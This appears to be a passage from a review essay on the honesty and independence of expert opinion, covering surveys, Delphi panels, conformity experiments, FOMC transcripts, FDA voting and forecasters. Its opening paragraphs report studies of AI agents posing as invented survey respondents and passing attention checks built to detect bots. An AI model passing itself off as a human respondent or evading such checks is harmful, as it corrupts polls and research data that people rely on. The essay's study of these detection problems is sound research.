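All these methods assume that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in online surveys while posing as an invented person. It faced 20 attention checks, which survey firms use to screen out bots and careless people, and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

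Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so a one-point lead was about 16 people. An attacker would still need accounts on a survey panel, and the pollster would have to select them. Westwood thinks polls that draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune.

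In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a managed panel, which tracks members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also say that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Their distinction is still a good one, because Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many were doing it.

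Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms for responses from AI agents. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and found that humans often failed several of them. They then used the five best tests in surveys of between 76 and 205 respondents on each platform. The share failing at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on the CloudResearch service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures were probably humans pasting in text.

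A study funded by Prolific gave lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector. Both studies found that the rate depended heavily on where the respondents came from.

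Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It was never caught, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, for a payment of $1. That should deter people who fake answers for the money, but it would not deter a sponsor who wants a particular result, since 52 answers would cost about $324, before the cost of getting accounts.

Real participants who cheat may be a bigger problem than fake ones, and checking that a human is present does not catch them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad with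 poor English who fill in surveys for money.

The defences that seem to work also reduce anonymity. A platform that tracks its members' identities and devices can identify them, so their answers are confidential at best. Randomised response could ease this conflict in large surveys, because an organiser can verify every respondent without learning any individual's true answer.

### From private conduct to professional opinion

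An AI specialist who hesitates over a survey is more likely to hold an awkward opinion, such as a safety researcher's view that her employer's tests are weak, than to be hiding misconduct, which is seldom the reason. People have similar motives for keeping quiet about either. Blair and colleagues attribute dishonest answers to the fear that others will judge or punish the respondent, and those others can include an employer or a hiring committee as well as a disapproving interviewer.

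Ong and Weiss could check answers because they knew who had cheated, but no record shows what a researcher really thinks about licensing AI models. Everyone also knows that cheating is frowned on, whereas which view of AI is embarrassing depends on the audience. If anonymity raised the share of worried answers by 10 points at one company and lowered it by 10 at another, a survey with equal numbers from each would show no effect. An organiser could analyse each employer separately, but small groups make it easier to re-identify people.

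If anonymous respondents differ from named ones by 12 points on a sensitive question and by 4 points on neutral ones, carelessness may explain 4 of the points and candour the other 8. The loss of care that Lelkes and colleagues found could do more damage in an expert survey, because forming an opinion, such as a forecast, takes more effort than admitting something one remembers, such as cheating.

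Experiments with professionals are rarer, and they test somewhat different things. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* describes a survey of doctors and nurses that drew unusually many refusals. The researchers suspected the numbers on the return envelopes, so they sent unnumbered ones to another random sample. The effect on participation was of borderline statistical significance. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* tested hiding scientific reviewers' names from one another, but not from the organisers.

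AI specialists may also be harder to reassure than the public, since Singer's 1984 survey suggests that educated people doubt promises of confidentiality more. The doubt is reasonable, because the National Research Council warns that courts can demand identified survey records. An organiser who deletes the link between names and answers has no identified records to hand over, and can easily explain this to respondents.

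Surveys that invite AI researchers from a list are less exposed to fake respondents than open panels are, unless anyone with the link can respond. But a personal invitation shows only who received the questions. A busy researcher can have an AI agent answer them, and the organiser would then record the agent's answers as a verified expert's opinion.

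## Experiments on status and conformity in expert groups

Experts who advise governments or draft standards often work in groups. They hear colleagues speak before them, know which colleagues are famous, and expect the others to remember what they said. As a result, a speaker may shift her answer towards the group's, and a reader may rate the same answer differently depending on whose name is on it. Researchers have mostly tested these two effects separately, on students, economists and reviewers for scientific journals.

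### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but each student sat with several others who, on Asch's instructions, sometimes all named the same wrong line. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, set out to separate two reasons for conforming. A student might treat the others' answers as evidence about the lines (informational influence), or she might want to meet their expectations and avoid ridicule (normative influence). Hiding who gave which answer should weaken only normative influence.

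In variations of the task, 101 students at New York University each judged 36 sets of lines. On 24 of them, three accomplices gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, everyone answered aloud in the same room. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, and lights showed them what they believed were the other participants' answers. Some students also wrote down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's.

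| What the student did first | Average errors, face to face | Average errors, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote her answer on a pad and erased it after each trial | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet that she kept | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's version of Asch's line-judging experiment, students made about a sixth fewer errors when they answered anonymously behind partitions. Most of the conformity remained, since students who judged the lines alone in Asch's experiments made fewer than one error on average. Deutsch and Gerard thought they had understated the effect of anonymity, because many students had not realised that the others couldn't identify them.

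Writing an answer on paper first removed between 64 and 77 per cent of the errors, and writing it on the erasable pad removed about a third. Even signing the answer did no harm in the anonymous version, since it committed the student to her own judgement rather than the group's. But the majority in this experiment was always wrong, so students had no reason to change their first answer. On a real panel, where the others may know something, the same commitment could make people less willing to correct a mistake.

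Deutsch and Gerard also told some of the anonymous students that they belonged to a team and the five teams with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students had more reason to be accurate, yet they made 12.47 errors on average, just over half of the possible 24. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without prompting, feeling obliged to the others. A drafting committee with a shared goal and a deadline could therefore feel pressure to agree even if nobody knew who had written what.

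From the 1980s, companies began using group decision support systems, in which people at networked computers type proposals and comments and choose among the proposals. Designers usually made the comments anonymous, expecting better decisions. Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, pooled 12 experiments, with 1,432 people in 332 groups, that compared anonymous and identified versions of these systems. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large.

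The correlation between anonymity and decision quality was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.12, so anonymity probably had at most a small effect in either direction. It didn't reliably produce more ideas or more satisfied participants. People wrote slightly more when anonymous (0.17) and made many more critical remarks (0.51). The effect on critical remarks varied a lot between experiments, averaging 0.68 where group members could see one another and 0.19 where they could not. In one experiment, anonymous people working apart were less critical than identified ones.

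Anonymity made groups franker in some settings without improving their decisions. The participants were mostly strangers who met for at most about 40 minutes and had little reputation to lose. Reputational models of herding predict a larger effect among people who will meet again, depend on one another for jobs or face a competitor. These experiments can't test that prediction.

### Seeing the numbers without the names

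Anonymity also does not reduce informational influence. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) isolated this influence almost completely in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12, each student in a private cubicle, and asked factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. Payment depended only on accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing.

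When students received feedback, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The researchers also measured how centrally the true value lay among the group's 12 estimates. They sorted the estimates and gave a score of 6 if the true value lay between the middle two, falling to 0 if it lay outside all of them. Feedback lowered the score by about one point. An official consulting a panel of experts affected in this way would see a narrower range of estimates, given with more confidence, and could easily mistake this for better evidence.

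The first estimates already seemed to vary less in the groups that were going to receive feedback. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students expected to feel uneasy if their numbers were too far from the others'. If so, expecting others to see their estimates made people more cautious, even though no names would appear.

The way an organiser averages the answers matters too. The true number of murders was 198. The median first estimate was 170, but a few very high guesses raised the mean to 838, and students in one condition saw the mean.

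Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, replied that influence can improve a group's estimate if it is shared equally. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of sweets in a jar. Participants answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. Each network had 40 people. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than the rest. A control group revised without feedback.

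In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell by 10 per cent and the error of its median by 12 per cent. The people who were most wrong at first changed their answers most, while those who were nearly right mostly kept theirs, which pulled the average towards the truth. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the person in the middle. The error of the group's average fell by 43 per cent when that person's first estimate lay in the direction of the truth and rose by 19 per cent when it did not.

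The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also saw a slight fall in collective error, and Becker and colleagues argue that the Zurich groups were too small to detect a modest improvement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of network structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

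Participants in the centralised networks didn't know that anyone was central, whereas members of a named panel would, because everybody looks at the famous professor's estimate. Removing names can't stop influence, but it makes it harder for panellists to give one person most of the weight. This seems a better argument for unattributed estimates than the hope that people will stop conforming.

### The Delphi method, round by round

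The Delphi method is meant to let panellists learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting. Organisers have used it for decades, and more recently for questions about AI risk.

1. The organiser sends every panellist the same question. Each answers alone, usually with a short explanation.
2. The organiser works out the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and sends them back with the explanations but without names.
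3. Panellists answer again. Anyone still far from the median says why.
4. The organiser repeats the feedback until the answers stop moving much, then reports the last median.

A Delphi panel's answers are therefore confidential rather than anonymous.

Suppose officials ask five experts what percentage of the AI companies covered by a draft rule already pay for outside safety tests. Their first answers are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 80, so the median is 25 and the middle three answers range from 20 to 40. An audit later finds that the true figure is 40.

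If the organiser sends back only the median and every expert moves halfway towards it, the second answers are 17.5, 22.5, 25, 32.5 and 52.5. The experts look much closer to agreement, and their average error has fallen from 21 points to 15. But the median is still 25, and the mean has moved from 35 to 30, further from the truth. If the experts always move towards the median by the same proportion, it will stay at 25 however many rounds the organiser runs.

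Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that explains this. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers. In the example, that is 625 = 25 + 600 in the first round and 250 = 100 + 150 in the second. The individuals improved on average because the variance fell, even though the squared error of their mean quadrupled. So researchers who measure individual accuracy can report that feedback helped in an experiment where the panel's final answer got worse.

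Now suppose the expert who said 40 explains that she has counted the testing contracts, while the others admit they were guessing. She stays at 40, and the others move to 30, 35, 38 and 45. The median is now 38. Delphi improved the estimate here because the people with the weakest evidence changed their estimates most, as also happened in the decentralised networks. It can fail if a well-informed expert gives way to a confident one who is wrong.

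Trials comparing Delphi with other methods generally favour it, but not always. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and found that in most, Delphi panels beat both ordinary discussion groups and a simple average of separate answers. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, asked groups factual questions and found no statistically significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi and face-to-face meetings, though Delphi did better than averaging participants' separate estimates.

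Other comparisons of this kind also conflict. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the conflict to an assumption that communication always helps or always harms, and that discussion is always better or always worse than exchanging numerical estimates. In its network model, the better method depends on the circumstances. A meeting in which two people do most of the talking resembles the model's centralised network, and it will do well if those two are right.

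### What anonymity adds to feedback and repetition

Unlike people in a meeting, members of a Delphi panel answer more than once, see a summary of the group's views, write instead of speaking, and don't know who said what. A trial that compares a Delphi panel with a meeting can't show which of these features caused a difference in results, but other experiments have varied them one at a time.

Estimates change little when people only answer the same question again. When students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment answered a question five times without feedback, neither the spread of their estimates nor their collective error changed much. In Becker and colleagues' control group, people who revised their estimates twice on their own reduced their individual error by 3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the decentralised networks, and the group's average and median did not improve significantly.

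Feedback has a much larger effect, and most of it comes early. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an estimation game played in groups of six. On one type of task, the median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. About nine-tenths of the gain came with the first revision, so an organiser with busy experts may lose little by stopping after two rounds. The form of the feedback may matter less. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar improvements whether people saw every estimate or only the average.

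Feedback can also spread mistakes. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory test of a version of Delphi in which participants knew little about one another but still influenced each other substantially, even on purely logical questions. The accuracy a group reached depended heavily on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted they were undecided, which is a reason to let panellists say they don't know.

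Anonymity is the part of the Delphi method with the weakest evidence of a benefit on its own. Postmes and Lea note that Delphi's designers relied on it heavily to prevent conformity. They also cite McLeod's earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies, in which groups using decision software made better decisions than unsupported groups, but took longer, agreed less and were less satisfied. When Postmes and Lea isolated anonymity, it made no difference to decision quality, so they suspect that the gains came from the structure of the procedure or from letting everyone contribute at once.

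Organisers would therefore probably improve accuracy more by collecting a written answer from each expert before anyone speaks than by hiding names afterwards. However, participants in the estimation experiments mostly exchanged numbers without reasons, and a Delphi panel of real experts should gain most from exchanging reasons. In that exchange, anonymity might help by letting experts abandon a position unnoticed, or hurt by hiding that several explanations came from people with the same employer.

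### One manuscript under different names

While the conformity experiments tested speakers, other experiments test readers by changing the name on an otherwise identical text. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of the team, Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The editor of the journal they had submitted the paper to invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Depending on the group, reviewers saw Smith as the corresponding author, Inoua as the corresponding author or no name at all. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

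For a cleaner comparison, the main analysis used 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, so any author name they saw was only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The size of the gap would depend on the journal's procedure. If an editor asked two independent reviewers and rejected the paper only when both recommended rejection, the paper would be rejected 5 per cent of the time under Smith's name, 23 per cent with no name and 43 per cent under Inoua's. Papers that this journal sent back for revision in 2018–2020 had a 93 per cent chance of publication, so the first decision largely determined whether a paper was published.

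An author's distinguished record might justify part of the difference, since reviewers can't check everything and the record is some evidence that the unchecked parts are sound. It can't justify all of it, because reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the manuscript's organisation and to its figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. Both men wrote the paper, but each named version showed reviewers only one of them, and the two groups of reviewers drew opposite conclusions.

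The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. A separate group of reviewers saw the author's name in the invitation, and among those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith's, compared with 28.5 per cent when it was Inoua's. Those who agreed to review it under Inoua's name judged it more mildly, so the difference between his name and no name was no longer statistically significant. Officials reading consultation responses don't choose authors this way, so the main comparison is the closer guide for them. The experiment used only one paper in one field, and the correct verdict on that paper is unknown.

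Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with short statements by prominent economists on various topics. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to nobody. Economists agreed significantly less when the mainstream name was replaced with a less mainstream one or removed, according to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019).

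Both results suggest that the mainstream name itself increases agreement. If agreement had dropped only for the less mainstream names, hostility towards those economists could have explained it. Relying on the source is more reasonable for someone reading a one-sentence claim than for a reviewer with a full manuscript, because a single sentence gives the reader little else to judge.

Some computer science conferences show reviewers the authors' names and others hide them, which allows a comparison closer to AI research, though without random assignment. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 leading conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see names, after adjustment for each conference's size, age and reputation. Those conferences may differ from the others in ways the analysis missed, but the direction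 of the difference matches the result for Inoua.

### Reviewers who sign

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, in which some reviewers were randomly chosen and asked to let the authors know who they were. Reviewers who fear that an author they criticise may one day judge their own work might be expected to write softer reports. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which runs a register of peer-review experiments, signing had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the time they took or whether they recommended publication, but reviewers asked to sign were significantly more likely to decline.

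In a later trial with 541 authors, 471 reviewers and 12 editors, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might*) told some reviewers that their signed reports could appear on the journal's website beside the published paper. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a digest for science editors, the prospect of publication again had no important effect on review quality, though it may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and lengthened the time they took. The *BMJ* still preferred open review on ethical grounds.

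Neither trial provides evidence that naming reviewers makes their reviews much better or much worse. But some invited reviewers declined, so random assignment does not ensure that those who wrote reviews were comparable across groups. If the reviewers most worried about retaliation declined, those who remained might have written frank reports under any rule, and the similar averages would not reflect the loss of the others.

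A government that opens a consultation to everyone can't tell who decided not to respond after reading that names would be published, whereas a journal can count refusals because it knows whom it invited. To measure how publishing names affects participation, the government would have to invite a list of experts, tell a random half that their names will be published, and compare the two halves' response rates and answers.

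## Expert committees and forecasters before and after their names were published

In October 1993, the members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their closed meetings since the mid-1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with the speakers' names. Economists have used the publication to test whether publicity reduces open dissent and improves preparation, because the members had not asked for the change and, unlike the students in most experiments, had careers at stake.

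### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) brings together the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, which did not attribute remarks to anyone. Members believed that staff erased the tapes, and staff did record over them, but they also kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to release the old transcripts, with speakers' names, after five years, and it later applied the same rule to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

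The Fed already published members' votes, but these understated how much members disagreed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989–1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. According to her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement 11.8 per cent of the time and non-voting members did so 19.3 per cent of the time. Only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents.

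Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the Fed's policy discussions before and after the 1993 revelation that transcripts were kept. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Formal votes did not change, which fits the explanation that publicity discouraged dissent, because votes were already public. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote in favour, as Meade and Stasavage had expected. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of the transcripts from the effects of other changes in the 1990s, including Greenspan's growing authority.

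### Measuring preparation and conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested whether transparency improved members' preparation as well as whether it reduced dissent. They studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy from notes they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed an interest rate and the others responded.

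To turn speech into numbers, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers do not choose the groups in advance. One topic might give high weight to "inflation", "prices" and "wages", another to "survey" and "forecast". The model estimates how much of each statement belongs to each of 40 topics. Hansen and colleagues kept the topics that best predicted the disagreements Meade had coded by hand. From these they calculated how closely each member's mix of topics matched the committee average and how likely a member with that mix was to agree with Greenspan. They also counted statements, questions and numbers.

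After 1993, members spoke about 30 per cent more words in the interest-rate discussion, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They seem to have read out longer prepared remarks and argued less. Other changes could explain some of this. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, and an influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor may have made discussion of interest rates more technical everywhere.

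Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by using a difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed instead of how much everyone changed. Members with little experience in the Fed should care most about publicity, because outsiders know least about their ability. Anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession, drops out of the comparison. For member *i* at meeting *t*, the equation is

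*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

where *y* is a measure of speech, α is the member's usual level, δ captures whatever affected everyone at that meeting, *E* is her years of experience in the Fed, *T* is 1 after the revelation and 0 before, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient φ shows how the effect of publicity varies with each extra year of experience. For numbers used in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. A member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague therefore increased her use of numbers by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 per meeting relative to his. The average before 1993 was 8.3, so the effect is about half.

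The table gives the same calculation for other measures. Each figure is a newcomer's change relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data topics | +24% | No clear change |
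| Similarity to the committee's topics, on one of three measures | −7% | +6% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the part of the meeting they could prepare for. When they had to react to Greenspan, they spoke less, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to their colleagues' topics.

As a check, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, and they found almost no significant effects. But the estimate for the use of numbers in the discussion of the economy was 47.5 per cent, almost the same as the estimate for the real date, though too imprecise to be significant. The time spent on data topics is stronger evidence of preparation, because it had not been rising faster among newcomers before 1993. The evidence of conformity is clearer in newcomers' silence than in their agreement,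 since the researchers found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure of dissent.

To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member scores highly if other influential members later take up her topics. Newcomers' influence on the topics Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by between 2 and 12 per cent, depending on the measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation probably had the larger effect. But a newcomer who correctly guesses what Greenspan will talk about next scores as well as one who persuades him to talk about it. The researchers don't infer that monetary policy improved.

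Members may also have moved their arguments to private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting, but apparently not the regional presidents. Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out the governors, so these visits probably don't explain the results.

### Did the recommendations get better?

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) analyses 5,570 interest-rate recommendations that 102 members of the Federal Open Market Committee made between 1970 and 2008. Before the committee agreed to publish its transcripts, governors disagreed with the chair 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regional presidents.

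Their statistical model assumes that some members are experts who know the state of the economy, while the rest are less certain and want to pass for experts. Members also have leanings, and presidents tended to favour higher interest rates than governors did. Once outsiders could read individual recommendations, a member who always leaned the same way risked looking biased, and both groups moved towards the middle. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publicity made recommendations more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms, and more accurate overall. This resembles the discipline effect in Morris's model, where an adviser protects her reputation by slanting her advice less.

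However, nobody observed which recommendations were correct. The model infers this from forecasts and the members' own behaviour, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The model also omits preparation, on the grounds that members' large staffs prepare them anyway.

The presidents' response to publicity also depended on their regions. After 1993, those from regions with high unemployment became more likely to recommend lower rates than their colleagues did, a pattern that was not clear before. Presidents answer to boards in their own regions as well as to national observers. An AI company's employee on a government panel that names its members may likewise write partly for her employer, even if officials are the intended readers.

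Together, the studies give good evidence that named transcripts made the FOMC's discussions more scripted and less interactive, and fairly good evidence that they reduced voiced dissent. It is still unclear whether decisions improved. Central banks have acted on the evidence anyway. In 2015 the Bank of England committed to publishing transcripts, with an eight-year delay, of the day when its committee members read out prepared positions, but not of the free discussion the day before. Kevin Warsh reviewed the Bank's practice in 2014, and Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects him to seek more open debate at Fed meetings.

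### Drug advisers who began to vote at the same moment

The FOMC changed who would learn what members said, but Greenspan still spoke first in the interest-rate discussion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees of outside experts who vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether the evidence shows that one is safe. Members voted aloud, one after another, until 2007, when the FDA switched to simultaneous voting but kept each member's vote public (Urfalino and Costa 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*).

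The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45 per cent under sequential voting to 26 per cent afterwards. But experts who have read the same trial data ought to agree fairly often, so agreement doesn't prove herding.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) used the change of procedure to separate the two. In their model, each expert votes yes if her own reading of the evidence is favourable enough. Some experts apply the same threshold whatever the others do. The rest adjust it to the votes they have already heard, so a string of yes votes can persuade them to approve a drug they would have rejected alone. Around half the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment in this way, but only about 9 per cent of the sequential votes, or about one vote on a panel of 12, were actual herd votes. The gap is plausible because earlier votes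 often agree with the expert's own view or are too evenly split to move her.

A single vote cast to follow other members can decide a close question, and it makes a divided panel look more certain than it is. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that people have underestimated the effect of oral voting and of abolishing it.

According to *Secrecy and Publicity in Votes and Debates* (2016), a blog post that quotes the two researchers' work, the FDA never considered making the votes secret, which would have protected panellists further. In 2005 a committee had voted narrowly in favour of the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, and it emerged that ten of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. If the votes had been secret, the public could not have checked whether those ten members changed the result.

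The same controversy complicates the evidence, because the FDA also tightened its rules on members' conflicts of interest in this period, so different kinds of people may have sat on the later panels. Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the discussion before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed split votes on FDA heart device panels between 1997 and 2005. Members seated where they would speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings with simultaneous voting. The early speakers may have won over most of the panel before anyone voted. Still, the drop in unanimity suggests that an organiser can reduce herding without hiding members' names.

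### Forecasters with and without names

Economic forecasting surveys can be compared because they have different rules about naming forecasters, though there is no sudden rule change to study. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) publishes each person's forecasts under a code. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* and the *Wall Street Journal* print names beside forecasts.

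Publicity can make named forecasters cautious, but it can also encourage them to depart from the consensus, because a forecaster who gets an unusual call right can become famous, which is good for her employer. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model in which firms pay forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy, and tested it on the Blue Chip panel. The model predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest from the consensus.

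Suppose 20 forecasters all believe that next year's growth will be 2 per cent with probability 0.6, 1 per cent with probability 0.3 and zero with probability 0.1. Those who forecast correctly split one unit of publicity equally. If all 20 say 2 per cent, each can expect 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 units. A forecaster who switches to zero can expect 0.1, because she would get the whole unit if she were right. Others then switch too, until 12 say 2 per cent, six say 1 per cent and two say zero. Each can now expect 0.05 units, and nobody gains by switching.

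The 20 forecasters share the same beliefs but appear to disagree. The two who publicly predict zero growth think it has only a one in ten chance. Trusting one of them would mislead a reader, but the full spread of forecasts gives the right probabilities. So a signed forecast that stands out may reflect the forecaster's incentives more than her evidence, and the same could be true of a named AI expert's dramatic prediction.

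Economists can test for exaggeration without knowing what a forecaster privately believes. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low. If forecasts above the consensus turn out too high much more than half the time, the forecasters were exaggerating their differences from the group, and if much less than half the time, they were staying too close to it, which is called herding. In *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, Clements (2015) applied a test of this kind to forecasts of annual growth and inflation and found that forecasters tended to exaggerate, except at the shortest horizon, when they tended to herd.

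One possible reason is that a bold forecast made a year ahead can still come true, while an unusual one made just before the official figures appear looks like a mistake. Prat's model instead predicts less conformity when outcomes arrive soon.

Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) also seem to differ from one another more than their information justifies, even though readers see only their codes, which suggests that publishing names is not the only cause of exaggeration. They may be keeping their survey answers consistent with the forecasts they publish under their own names, or they may be overconfident in their own information.

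One clear benefit of publishing names is that outsiders can look for bias. Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched the *Wall Street Journal* panel to voter registrations and political donations, which would have been impossible with codes alone. Democratic forecasters' growth predictions rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to Republicans' when a Democrat held the White House. Lakdawala, one of the team, writes that they could identify the politics of 122 of more than 300 economists, and that partisan optimism made forecasts less accurate.

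These forecasters kept their bias even though a national newspaper published their names. Publishing the names made it possible to detect the bias, but only after researchers had analysed nearly 40 years of forecasts. It is unknown whether the same people would be more partisan if they were identified only by a code. The surveys differ in their members, questions and timing, so a fair test would compare forecasts that the same person gave in the same month to a survey that publishes names and one that uses codes.

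### The OpenReview leak

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, keeps its reviewers' names confidential from authors. On 27 November 2025 the conference learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing, had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who recommend which papers to accept). Someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, about 45 per cent of the conference's papers, and put them online.

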